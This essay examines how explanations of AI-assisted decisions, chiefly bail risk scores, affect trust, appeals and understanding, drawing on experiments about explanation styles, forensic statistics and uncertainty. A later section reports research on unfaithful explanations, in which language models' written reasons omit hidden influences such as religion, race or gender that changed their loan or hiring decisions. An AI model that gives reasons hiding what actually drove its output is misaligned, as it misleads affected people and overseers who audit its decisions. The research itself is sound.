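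Other researchers have found a clearer preference. Henning and Langenbach cite a 2023 study by Greta Warren and colleagues in which a system judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People trusted the system more when it gave counterfactual explanations than when it gave causal ones. Henning and Langenbach also cite Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, who found that an automated decision by a public body seemed more trustworthy with a causal explanation than with none. Nobody has yet shown that either style is better in general.

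Counterfactuals are practical for complex models because a developer can find one by changing the inputs until the output changes, without describing how the model works inside. But a truthful counterfactual may refer to something nobody can change. If a pretrial tool counts age, the explanation for a young defendant might be "if you had been ten years older, the score would have been lower", which few courts would want to publish.

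### What the letters left out

Henning and Langenbach studied administrative decisions, not judicial ones, and chose cases in which clear conditions determined the result, such as whether a daycare centre had a free place. They say they cannot tell how the reasons would perform in decisions that are contested, need discretion or rest on correlations.

A refusal of bail that relies on a risk score is all of these. A court could follow the form of the causal letter and write, "You missed a court date last year and have a charge pending, so the tool gives you three points." This explains the score, but it doesn't explain jail in the way that "there is no place" explains why someone didn't get one, because most people with three points came back to court.

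The letters also gave no reasons for the rules themselves. The asylum seeker learned that only spouses and minor children counted as family for this purpose, but not why a sister didn't. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that such reasons are often left out. Developers of explainable AI, which are tools for explaining a model's output, have mostly focused on "mechanistic" information, such as how a model processes its inputs and weighs each factor. People subject to a decision also need to know what the system is for and which norms and values guide its use. Kolarova and Schmude call an account of those norms a justification.

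For the defendant, a justification would have to explain why a 30 per cent risk of missing court is enough to keep someone in jail. None of the experiments described here included such an explanation. It might raise fairness ratings further, but it could also lower them by making people notice that somebody chose the cut-off.

### Explaining AI to people who lost in court

A more recent experiment, described in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, did concern a court. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read a process explanation of how the AI worked, others read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the rest read no explanation.

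The explanations had large effects. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Affective trust, a more emotional kind of confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read the process explanation and to 4.33 among those who read the outcome explanation. Both averages were still above the middle of the scale, so participants who read an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

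We can conclude that explanations raised trust in AI-assisted rulings, but not that they closed the gap in trust with ordinary rulings, because the release includes no comparison with a judge who worked without AI.

The German participants cared a good deal about whether the reasons dealt with the applicant's own case, but in the Dublin results a general description of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the particular recommendation. This may be because the studies asked different questions. A general description can help people judge whether a process is reliable, but they need to hear about the applicant to judge whether that person got a fair answer. It's also possible that a description of an unfamiliar technology reassures people more than a statement of daycare rules, which they might have guessed.

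A Norwegian experiment could show whether explanations make AI court judgments seem fairer. In *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?*, Bentsen and Johannesson describe presenting vignettes to a broad, representative sample of Norwegians. In some vignettes AI supports a human judge, and in others it decides alone. The researchers also vary whether anyone can explain how the system works. The abstract does not report results.

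### Similar cases, audits and statistics

Researchers who study hiring have compared more styles of explanation than those who study courts. In *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024), 3,068 Americans each read about one job applicant, who was either above or below average. A human expert or an AI system recommended hiring the applicant, recommended against it or remained neutral. Some participants saw no explanation and the others saw one of five styles, listed here with what each might look like in the bail case:

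- Case-based: a similar case from the data that the system learned from. ("A defendant with the same record missed court in 2023.")
- Certification-based: the results of an audit of the system. ("Independent auditors tested this tool and approved it.")
- Sensitivity-based: how the result would change if the person's details were different, which is close to a counterfactual. ("Without the pending charge, the score would be two.")
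- Input-based: figures for how much each detail counted. ("Missed date, two points; pending charge, one point.")
- Demographic-based: statistics about the people in the data or about their results. ("Of people in this group, 30 in 100 missed a date.")

Some explanation styles made the AI's recommendation seem fairer than giving no explanation, but none did so for the human expert's recommendation. The researchers conclude that case-based, certification-based and sensitivity-based explanations can narrow or even eliminate the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human recommendations.

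Demographic explanations did worst for the AI. In a regression comparing the styles, sensitivity-based and case-based explanations were each about 0.62 ahead of demographic ones, certification was 0.39 ahead and input-based explanations were 0.27 ahead. These differences are on the regression's scale, not in points on the rating scale. For comparison, a recommendation to hire was 0.37 ahead of a recommendation not to hire. When the human expert gave a demographic explanation, people understood the recommendation less well than when the expert gave no explanation.

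Risk scores are usually presented in the style that did worst, as a statistic about other people's results, such as "Of people in this group, 30 in 100 missed a court date." The reluctance to rely on bare statistical evidence seems to extend to bare statistical explanation, although a job application is very different from a bail hearing.

The success of the case-based style is harder to interpret. According to *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, earlier studies by Reuben Binns and colleagues in 2018 and Jonathan Dodge and colleagues in 2019 found that people usually saw case-based explanations as less fair than other kinds. Both groups also suggested that the situation and the result may affect people more than the style does, especially when each person sees only one style.

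A case-based explanation supports a decision by pointing to a similar defendant in the tool's data. The defendant could fairly ask why another person's missed court date should count against them. Lawyers might expect these explanations to do well because courts routinely reason from earlier cases, but a judge who cites a precedent argues that the same principle governs both cases, while the tool shows only that the two defendants are similar.

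### When more detail makes things worse

Several findings suggest that telling people as much as possible is not always best, even if individualised reasons are better than abstract ones. Henning and Langenbach cite a 2016 experiment by René Kizilcec, in which an algorithm adjusted the marks that students received from their classmates. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they read an explanation of how it worked. But their trust fell again when the explanation contained too much information. Students who got the mark they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they read.

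*Who Made That Decision and Why?* describes a 2021 study by Niels van Berkel and colleagues in which people thought a decision process was fairer when they read about the factors in plain text than when they saw them in a scatterplot, a chart that marks each case as a dot.

In the German study, the university letter was an exception to the general pattern. Averaged over official and machine, the empty phrase raised its rating by 0.51 points, while the abstract rule, which was much longer than in the other letters, raised it by only 0.17. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the length put people off but note that their design cannot show this.

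The facts of the case suggest another explanation. The applicant's final grade of 1.90 met the limit of 2.10, because lower grades are better in Germany. Someone who read only the rule saw that she had met the one condition they could check and had still failed, so a correct decision could look like a mistake. The causal letter cleared this up because it gave the real reason, that she had earned too few credits in biological psychology.

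A favourable result may do more than any style of explanation to make a decision seem fair. In an online experiment that the psychologist Pfeuffer helped to run, 929 people judged AI systems that allocated resources with low, balanced or high transparency. Whether the result was favourable predicted perceived fairness and trust better than any other single factor. A 2022 study by Avital Shulner-Tal and colleagues, also summarised in *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, found that explanations had a significant effect on perceived fairness when the result was positive but a negligible one when it was negative.

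This isn't true everywhere. Every applicant in the German letters lost, as did everyone in the Dublin study, and the explanations still had large effects. Courts need explanations mainly for the people who lose, so these two studies are closer to what courts do and probably deserve more weight here.

### Respect or accuracy?

The Dublin researchers think explanations work mainly through respect. They report that explanations made the process feel fairer, which in turn raised trust, and that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between the two. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says in the press release that an explanation signals the court's respect for people's need to understand a decision that affects them. This is close to Tyler's view that people read their treatment as a sign of their standing. It also fits Demir and colleagues' finding that people rated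 AI judges lower for how they treated the parties.

In the John Smith bail experiment, Chen and colleagues attributed more than half of the fairness gap to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness.

The two accounts can both be right because they answer different questions. The American researchers asked why people rate a machine lower than a human, and the Dublin researchers asked why people trust an AI-assisted ruling more once they have an explanation. An explanation could raise trust even if a lack of explanation wasn't what lowered it.

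The researchers also measured different things. John did not ask readers about respect, so that study could not find an effect of it. The Dublin release mentions no measure of perceived accuracy, so the Dublin study may not have been able to find an effect of that.

Both sets of percentages come from statistical models that assume people can keep these beliefs apart. The German data give some reason to doubt this. Ratings of the decision and the treatment were very closely correlated (0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match), and both tended to be higher when people found the decision easier to understand. If people form one overall impression and answer every question from it, their ratings of respect may partly reflect how annoyed they were.

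Two findings count in favour of accuracy and thoroughness. Explanations based on an audit made the AI recruiter seem fairer, although an audit concerns the quality of the tool and involves no special regard for the applicant. The German letters were all equally polite, yet ratings rose most when a sentence applied the rule to the applicant, which shows that the decision-maker looked at the case. Readers probably assumed that an official had done so but doubted that a machine had, which would explain why the machine's ratings rose more. Research by David Newman and colleagues on personnel decisions, which *Who Made That Decision and Why?* also cites, similarly suggests that people dislike algorithms because they expect them to ignore the wider context.

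But a defender of the respect account can argue that taking the trouble to answer someone individually is itself a form of respect, and the German study cannot rule that out. Researchers could separate the effects of respect and information by comparing a warm letter that contains no information with a curt but fully informative one.

If people respond mainly to respect, a court could raise trust in a poor tool by writing considerately about it. If they respond mainly to signs of accuracy, the court would have to show, or at least appear to show, that the tool works. These participants' reactions don't establish whether the explanations are true, because none of them could check what they read.

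### Is it good news when fewer people appeal?

The press release presents the lower intention to appeal, like the higher trust, as a benefit of explaining decisions. This is partly right. Appeals take time and money, and a defendant who understands that the refusal was correct is better off without a hopeless appeal. Fewer appeals would also help courts with backlogs.

But appeals are also how courts find mistakes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the right to challenge a judgment and the possibility of appealing to a human judge important safeguards. Appeals have a further benefit when a tool is involved. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that a court-ordered improvement to an algorithm reaches every case the system handles. If the defendant with the hospital stay appealed and won, the officials responsible for the tool might start recording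 medical excuses, which would help people who never appealed.

Whether a fall in appeals is good therefore depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court refuses bail to 100 people and is wrong about 20 of them. Without explanations, 10 of those 20 appeal, as do 40 of the other 80. When the court begins to explain its decisions, the total number of appeals falls from 50 to 30.

In one version, the explanations make everyone a little more trusting. Appeals fall evenly across both groups, and only 6 of the 20 wrongly refused people appeal, so four more of them stay in jail without a challenge. In another version, the explanations show people which facts the court relied on. The defendant with the hospital stay sees that the court counted the missed date and overlooked the reason for it. In this version, 16 of the 20 wrongly refused people appeal, along with only 14 of the other 80. The total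 number of appeals is again 30, but six more wrongly refused people than before have a chance to get the mistake corrected.

A court cannot tell from the number of appeals alone whether explanations inform people or merely soothe them, but it could tell by counting how many appeals succeed. If the appeal court catches every mistake, 20 per cent of appeals succeed before the change (10 of 50). After the change, the share stays at 20 per cent if the explanations merely soothe people (6 of 30) but rises to about 53 per cent if they inform people (16 of 30).

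The Dublin study could not measure this because its participants only imagined losing and had no facts of their own to compare with the court's reasons. They also stated only an intention to appeal, whereas filing an appeal may depend on a lawyer's advice, a deadline and a fee. The fall of 0.8 or 0.9 points shows that explanations make people less inclined to fight a decision, which is worrying if the decision is wrong.

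A causal reason can be more useful than a counterfactual to a person deciding whether to appeal, because it lists the facts that the court used and the reader can check them. A counterfactual may hide the fact that matters. "If you had no pending charge, your score would have been two" is true of the invented defendant, but it leaves out the missed court date, which is the part the defendant could contest. Henning and Langenbach note that there are usually several possible counterfactuals and that picking the right one is difficult. The court, or the company that sold the tool, would choose which one to give.

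People also differ in how well they can use an explanation. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that parties who know about AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who don't. A defence lawyer who has seen a tool many times knows that it doesn't record hospital stays. A defendant without such a lawyer may read the same explanation and conclude that the computer has considered everything.

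*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a letter that would help both of them. The authority would add a sentence beginning "To succeed on appeal, you would need to provide evidence showing", followed by whatever the file lacked. For the defendant, it could end "that you had a medical reason for missing last year's court date". Template letters can already do some of this, but AI would make it much cheaper to tailor the sentence to each person. Such a letter might well lead to more appeals, and a court that judged its explanations by how few people appealed would wrongly count it as a failure.

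## Do lay people understand the numbers and the legal language?

People can like an explanation without understanding it. The German and Dublin participants rated how fair or trustworthy a decision seemed after reading a reason for it, but a high rating doesn't show that they could repeat the reason correctly. Courts have faced this problem before, because expert witnesses have presented probabilities to juries for decades, mostly about DNA.

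Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 American adults a written case in which Brian Kelly was accused of sexually assaulting a woman in her home. She could not identify him, he did not fit her first description, and he had a believable alibi. When participants read that the laboratory tests were inconclusive, 3.6 per cent voted to convict. They were then asked to suppose that the tests had linked Kelly to her bathroom, through either DNA on a tap or a shoeprint on the freshly waxed floor. The share voting to convict rose to 24.1 per cent with the DNA and 9.9 per cent with the shoeprint.

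The expert described the strength of the match in one of three ways. The table gives the versions for moderately strong DNA evidence. Other participants read a figure of one million instead of 100, or read that the support was "very strong". The last column covers all versions of each format.

| Format | What the expert told the jurors | Accepted a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability | About one person in 100 has a DNA profile consistent with the sample | 78% |
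| Likelihood ratio | These results are 100 times more likely if the DNA came from Kelly than if it came from a random person | 86% |
| Verbal scale | The evidence offers "moderate support" for the view that the DNA came from Kelly | 26% |

One false reading was that the DNA was 100 times more likely to have come from Kelly than from a random person. Another was that there was only one chance in 100 that it came from anybody else. The testimony only describes how rare the profile is, although both readings sound like it. In a town of 50,000 men, about 500 would match, and the DNA alone gives no reason to pick Kelly out of the 500. Misreading the testimony this way is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of a match if the suspect is innocent with the chance that he is innocent if he matches.

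Nearly half of the participants (49.1 per cent) accepted the opposite mistake, that the match had little value because many other people could have left the trace. The match had considerable value, since it cut the number of possible sources in the town from 50,000 to 500. More than a quarter of participants accepted both this mistake and its opposite. Yet participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6.03 out of 7 on average.

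Verdicts varied with the mistakes people made. Of those who accepted only the prosecutor's version, 32 per cent convicted, compared with 3 per cent of those who accepted only the defence's version and 15 per cent of those who accepted neither. Some people may have chosen a verdict first and then agreed with whichever statement fit it.

### Did any format help?

The verbal scale did best in the table, but much of its success may be due to the test. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers and suggest that participants may simply have agreed with statements that resembled the testimony. The false readings contained numbers, so they resembled the numerical formats but not "moderate support". In a 2021 experiment by Bali and others, 84 per cent of people who had seen the verbal scale failed to spot the fallacy, compared with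 74 per cent of those who had seen match probabilities.

The fallacy also seems much rarer when nobody suggests it. In two studies, researchers asked people how likely guilt was before and after the testimony. Between 2 and 9 per cent of answers fitted the fallacy in one study, and between 13 and 17 per cent in the other. This suggests that jurors rarely commit the fallacy on their own, but at trial a prosecutor can offer the wrong paraphrase in a closing speech. In one study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, even people working in criminal justice accepted the fallacy 15 per cent of the time, and students of forensic medicine did so 69 per cent of the time.

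People can also misread verbal labels. When an expert said that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution, 64 per cent of participants in another of the reviewed studies took it as a reason to think the defendant *less* likely to be guilty. When the expert gave a number instead, 13 per cent did. Showing people the whole scale, with the range of numbers behind each label, reduced the share from 64 to 32 per cent.

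Experts are inconsistent in the verbal labels they use for the strength of evidence. On one British scale, "very strong support" means a likelihood ratio between 10,000 and one million. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a statistical scale on which a ratio between 30 and 100 counts as very strong evidence. The article also concludes that the measured strength of facial comparison evidence is modest compared with the phrases forensic organisations use to describe it.

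Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested whether people understand the numbers better when the expert explains them. They used videos of testimony, which are closer to a trial than a page of text. Among people who heard the explanation, 3 per cent changed their estimates by the amount the likelihood ratio implied, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others. These figures leave out people whose answers could have been right for the wrong reason. The prosecutor's fallacy was committed by 13 per cent of people who heard the explanation and 17 per cent of those who did not, but the researchers did not regard this as evidence of an improvement.

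The format of an expert's conclusion may matter less when people read it in context. *Current state*, an article on assessing DNA that may have been transferred, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which lay people read an entire expert report instead of a short extract. Their assessments did not differ significantly between match probabilities, likelihood ratios, verbal terms and categorical conclusions. Morrison and colleagues conclude that research has not yet shown which format is best.

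### When doubting the number is reasonable

To judge whether people use a number correctly, researchers need to know what correct use would be. They take it from Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a belief when new evidence arrives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a juror thinks the odds that Kelly left the DNA are 1 to 1,000, and then hears that the match has a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds become 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10, a chance of about 9 per cent. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy ignores the starting odds and concludes that the odds are 100 to 1, a chance of about 99 per cent.

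Researchers can also use the rule to calculate how much weight a person gave the evidence, by dividing the person's odds after the testimony by their odds before it. This weight was nearly always far too small. In the studies that Morrison and colleagues compared, testimony with a ratio of one million often changed the typical participant's odds by a factor of less than ten. People also seemed to distinguish only between small and large ratios. In one experiment, they reacted alike to ratios of 5 and 55, and more strongly, but again alike, to ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000.

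But people who give a number less weight than its face value have not always misunderstood it. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely it was that an innocent man would match by coincidence, through a laboratory error or because someone had planted the evidence. If a juror thinks the laboratory makes a false match once in 100 cases, a match can't raise the odds of guilt much more than 100 times, even if the coincidence rate is one in a million. When the researchers included each participant's own doubts in the formula, participants had given DNA evidence about the right weight. They still gave shoeprints too little weight, perhaps because television had not taught them to see shoeprints as proof.

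The result also depended on how people gave their answers. Participants who chose from a list of 17 chances, ranging from impossible to certain, changed their estimates by an average factor of about 100 after hearing about DNA. Those who wrote down their own odds changed them by a typical factor of only 1.5 across both kinds of evidence. The list may have helped people express what they believed, or led them to make bigger changes than they otherwise would have.

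A defendant who doubts a risk score can be in the same position as the sceptical juror. If they missed a court date last year while they were in hospital, they have good reason to give the figure of 30 in 100 less weight, but a test that compared their belief with the printed number would count this as a misunderstanding.

### The bail score in four versions

A court could tell the defendant about the score in at least four ways, all of them true to the tool's output.

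| Format | Wording | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "You have a 30 per cent risk of missing court" | That the figure describes a group |
| Frequency | "Of 100 people with your score, 30 missed a court date" | That the other 70 came |
| Positive frequency | "Of 100 people with your score, 70 came to court" | That the other 30 did not |
| Label | "High risk" | The number, and who decided that it was high |

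Category labels such as "high risk" change people's judgments most. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises a 2014 experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues, in which 211 people who had reported for jury duty read about a sexual offender and his result on the Static-99R, a tool that estimates the risk of a new sexual offence. His score was either low or high, and the report expressed it as a category, as a comparison with other offenders, or as the percentage of similar offenders who reoffended.

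People saw the high scorer as notably more dangerous when they read the label than when they read either kind of statistic. With the percentages, they rated the low scorer and the high scorer almost identically, so the percentages did not help them distinguish low risk from high, which is the tool's purpose. Nearly everyone thought the man would probably reoffend within five years, whatever they had read. People who read about a low score tended to call the result unimportant and hard to understand, perhaps because it contradicted what they already believed about sexual offenders. A later study adapted from this one, *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, found that perceptions of risk also depended on the reader's personality.

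Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, found that 155 people who had served on criminal juries also reacted strongly to labels. Those who heard only that a defendant was a "medium risk", or only what treatment he needed, severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent. Giving a rate of reoffending lowered the estimates, and adding visual aids or examples made no further difference. The format did not change what the former jurors would have decided about sentencing or release.

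People who see only a label can therefore tell that one defendant is riskier than another but exaggerate the risk, while people who see only a percentage may not know whether it is high. A court could reasonably give both, along with a comparison: "Of 100 people with your score, 30 missed a court date; among all defendants, 15 did." (The 15 is invented.) Showing people the whole verbal scale similarly made them less likely to misread "weak support", but none of these studies tested this format on defendants.

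For the other three wordings, the closest evidence comes from professionals. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave invented cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Each case described the chance of success or of failure, as a probability or a frequency. Neither choice affected whether participants recommended release with or without conditions. Participants were more likely to recommend conditions at high risk than at low risk when the defendant was White, but not when the defendant was Black.

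The defendant's family might well react differently to "70 came to court" than to "30 missed a court date", because they don't read such figures regularly. None of these experiments tested all four wordings on lay readers in a bail case.

The design of the whole report may matter more than any one phrase. According to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), a redesigned report can lead judges in New York City to use the tool's recommendation more often and so reduce detention. But ideas42 measured success by use, and judges may follow a clearer report more often without better understanding what the score leaves out.

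### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Even "30 in 100" is more precise than the data behind it. If the tool's designers had data on only 100 past defendants with this score, the usual margin of error would put the underlying rate between about 21 and 39 in 100. With 1,000 past defendants, the range would narrow to between about 27 and 33. A judge who detains people above a risk of 25 in 100 might detain a defendant after seeing only the single figure, but hesitate if shown that the range was 21 to 39.

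Expressing a figure's uncertainty in numbers made people less confident in the figure but did not reduce their trust in its source, according to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The study used statistics of the kind that appear in the news, but its result is relevant to officials who may fear that printing the range would make the court look unsure of itself. The drop in confidence is appropriate, because the figure is uncertain. In Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles adds that presenting rough estimates as absolutes may do harm if people "end up feeling misled".

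Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, describe a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty did not undermine credibility. But they thought it unclear how far this applied during the COVID-19 pandemic, when so much was uncertain at once. It is also unclear how far it applies to bail hearings. Readers of a news story can ignore the range around a figure, but a defendant who learns that the court is unsure of the figure and is still sending them to jail may reasonably trust the court less. The court can't restore that trust by hiding the range.

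Giving a range instead of a single figure seems to make little difference to the professionals who make these decisions. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025), 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers saw a risk of 30, 40 or 50 per cent, or a range from 30 to 50 per cent. Whether they saw one value or the range did not affect their decisions about release. They interpreted the figure subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky. More precise reporting therefore can't make up for a missing cut-off, because readers set their own.

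### Judgments in plain language

The defendant has to understand the legal language as well as the numbers. The judgment may say that the court "is not satisfied that conditions would secure attendance", which most people would need to read twice. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that such language makes the public lose trust in the judicial system, and describes two ways for a computer to simplify it. A program can pick out sentences from the opinion and join them, which keeps the judge's words but may still be hard to read. Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the opinion in another style, such as an essay for a twelve-year-old or a series of social media posts.

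Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Legalese*, used an AI assistant to write simplified summaries of judicial opinions and tested them in a survey experiment. The summaries helped respondents understand the key features of a ruling, and respondents thought they were good. They helped people with less formal education most, whom courts struggle most to reach. The AI summaries were also easier for non-experts to understand than existing summaries by human experts. Current models are much more capable than those of 2023, so repeating the experiment might well show larger gains.

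This is better evidence than a fairness rating because Ash and colleagues looked at what people understood as well as what they liked. It also fits the finding that careful judicial reasoning has only a weak effect on people who read just a news story about a ruling. A court that publishes its own plain summary doesn't have to rely on a reporter to convey its reasons. Some courts have gone further, such as Arizona's Supreme Court, which uses AI-generated video presenters.

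But a summary can be easy to understand and wrong. Suppose a model turns "the court is not satisfied that conditions would secure attendance" into "the judge decided that you would not come back to court". This is much clearer, but it replaces a finding about risk with a prediction that the judge never made and that the tool's figure of 30 in 100 would contradict. A summary that reads "the judge refused release because you missed court last year" might leave out the judge's explanation of why the hospital stay was not enough. The defendant would think that nobody had listened, and might appeal on a ground that the full judgment already answers.

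A comprehension test catches such errors only if its questions come from the full opinion and cover the altered passage. If the questions come from the summary, a reader who has absorbed the mistake gets full marks. A defendant who needs the summary probably can't check it against the original. The judge who wrote the opinion can check it, and reading a one-page summary before it goes out would take only a few minutes.

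## Can an explanation be accepted and still mislead?

A judge can check a plain-language summary against the full opinion. An explanation of a complex model's result is harder to check because there is no readable original to compare it with. The explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent, persuasive explanation can still leave out what influenced the result. Someone who reads only the explanation can judge how plausible it is, but not whether it is faithful.

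### A simple model that imitates a complex one

The points tool in the bail case hardly needs a separate explanation, since anyone can add two points and one. Suppose the court replaces it with a more complex tool that nobody can read directly. The new tool starts everyone at a risk of 5 per cent and adds 5 percentage points for a pending charge. A missed court date adds 20 percentage points if the defendant is under 25, but only 2 if the defendant is 25 or older. The defendant is 21, with one missed date and a pending charge, so the tool estimates a risk of 30 per cent. For a 30-year-old with the same record, it would estimate 12 per cent.

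One common way to explain such a tool is to fit a simple model that imitates it for cases close to this one. LIME, a well-known method, makes slightly altered copies of the defendant's record, runs each through the tool, and looks for a weighted sum that reproduces the scores. If the copies have ages from 19 to 23, age never changes the score, so it gets no weight. The defendant would read, "Your missed court date added 20 points and your pending charge added 5. Your age made no difference." The explanation gives the right total, but the defendant would not learn that an older person with the same record would have scored 12. If the copies covered a wider range of ages, age would get some weight, so the explanation depends on a setting that the defendant never sees.

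Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call this kind of explanation a rationalisation. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the weights that explain one person's refused loan would be wrong for another applicant. They make the same complaint about SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs, which they compare to splitting a taxi fare. In their example, the ride costs $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone and $20 for both. Alice adds $10 if she is counted first and $5 if she is counted second, so her share is the average, $7.50. That may be a fair way to split the fare, but it doesn't describe how the ride was priced.

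### Reasons that leave out what mattered

A language model can explain its answer, and many models first write out their reasoning in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates these reasons word by word, like any other text, and they need not include every detail that shifted the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that mattered and unsound if it cites one that did not.

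In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences missing from language models' stated reasons for deciding whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. They tested seven models on sets of 1,336 to 2,500 cases. Another model suggested details that might affect the decision and wrote two versions of a case that differed in one such detail. The researchers counted a detail as an influence if changing it reliably moved decisions in one direction, and as a hidden influence if the tested model's reasons cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

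One of the details was a sentence about a loan applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasons in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem when refusing the loan, and as outweighed by a good credit record when approving it. Either set of reasons would look sensible to someone who read only that one.

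All seven models had some hidden influence of this kind. In hiring, five of them favoured women, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, without citing gender as a reason. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which models were instructed not to discriminate. Claude Sonnet 4 still changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning mentioned neither in any of those cases.

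The tests covered hiring, lending and admissions and used models that have since been replaced, so the rates may not carry over to courts. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that a hidden influence is not necessarily improper. They used an automatic check to determine whether the reasons cited a detail. It agreed with human readers on 84 per cent of a test sample, and its errors mostly led the researchers to miss hidden influences rather than report false ones.

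### Can a model's reasons predict what it will do?

There is also evidence in favour of written reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models saw an answer, with and without its explanation, and predicted what the original model would answer about a slightly different patient.

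Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations reduced the observers' errors by 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations of the same answer written by a different model. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain some information that an outsider would lack.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, where they removed only 6 per cent of errors, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. This is discouraging for courts, because a bail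 ruling is at least as similar to a moral dilemma as it is to predicting diabetes.

Some of the failures come from chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are poorly suited to written explanations, partly because a model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time. Mayne and colleagues measured this randomness in two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. They estimate that it explains about a third of the gap between one model's explanations and perfect ones, and about a seventh for the other, so most of the gap has some other cause.

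### Why acceptance is not enough

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) argues that an explanation should be faithful even when the ruling is correct and the public accepts it. He defines an explanation as information that leads its audience to a *justified* understanding. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory also feel that they understand American politics. By this standard, the empty phrase about "applicable regulations" that raised ratings in the German letters explained nothing.

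Lazar argues that people who run computational systems have the power to shape other people's prospects and choices, and that using this power for good ends is not enough to make it normatively legitimate. They must also stay within limits, follow rules that treat like cases alike, and answer to people who challenge them. And they must have the right to decide, which Lazar thinks comes from the community's authorisation.

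Lazar thinks a state that does all of this still could not be legitimate if its citizens had no way to find out. Citizens can't hold officials to limits if they can't tell whether officials respect them, and they have little power over rulers who act in secret. Lazar proposes a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. Officials who rely on a model can meet this requirement only if they can explain their use of it.

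In the example of the complex bail tool, the whole town might accept the explanation that age made no difference. Nobody would then ask why the court treats a missed court date as ten times as serious for a 21-year-old as for a 30-year-old. There may be a good reason, but the town can't judge it without knowing about the difference.

Lazar's publicity requirement is only that reasonably competent people be *able* to check. Few ordinary citizens could assess a risk tool, but a community could plausibly leave much of the checking to defence lawyers, journalists and researchers. He does not think satisfying the defendant is enough, because officials owe the explanation to the community that authorised them.

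### What caused the result, and what makes it right

Babic and colleagues think that people can trust a model without knowing how it works. Doctors have given paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of trials and regulators. On this view, a model needs evidence that it is reliable and an acceptable ethical case for how its benefits and harms fall on people. Babic and colleagues also distinguish the reason that moved someone to act, which a causal explanation should supply, from a reason that makes the act right, which a justification should supply.

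A good causal explanation can even count against a decision. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open system for allocating donated organs. It uses widely accepted factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, so people who understood it perfectly would trust it less.

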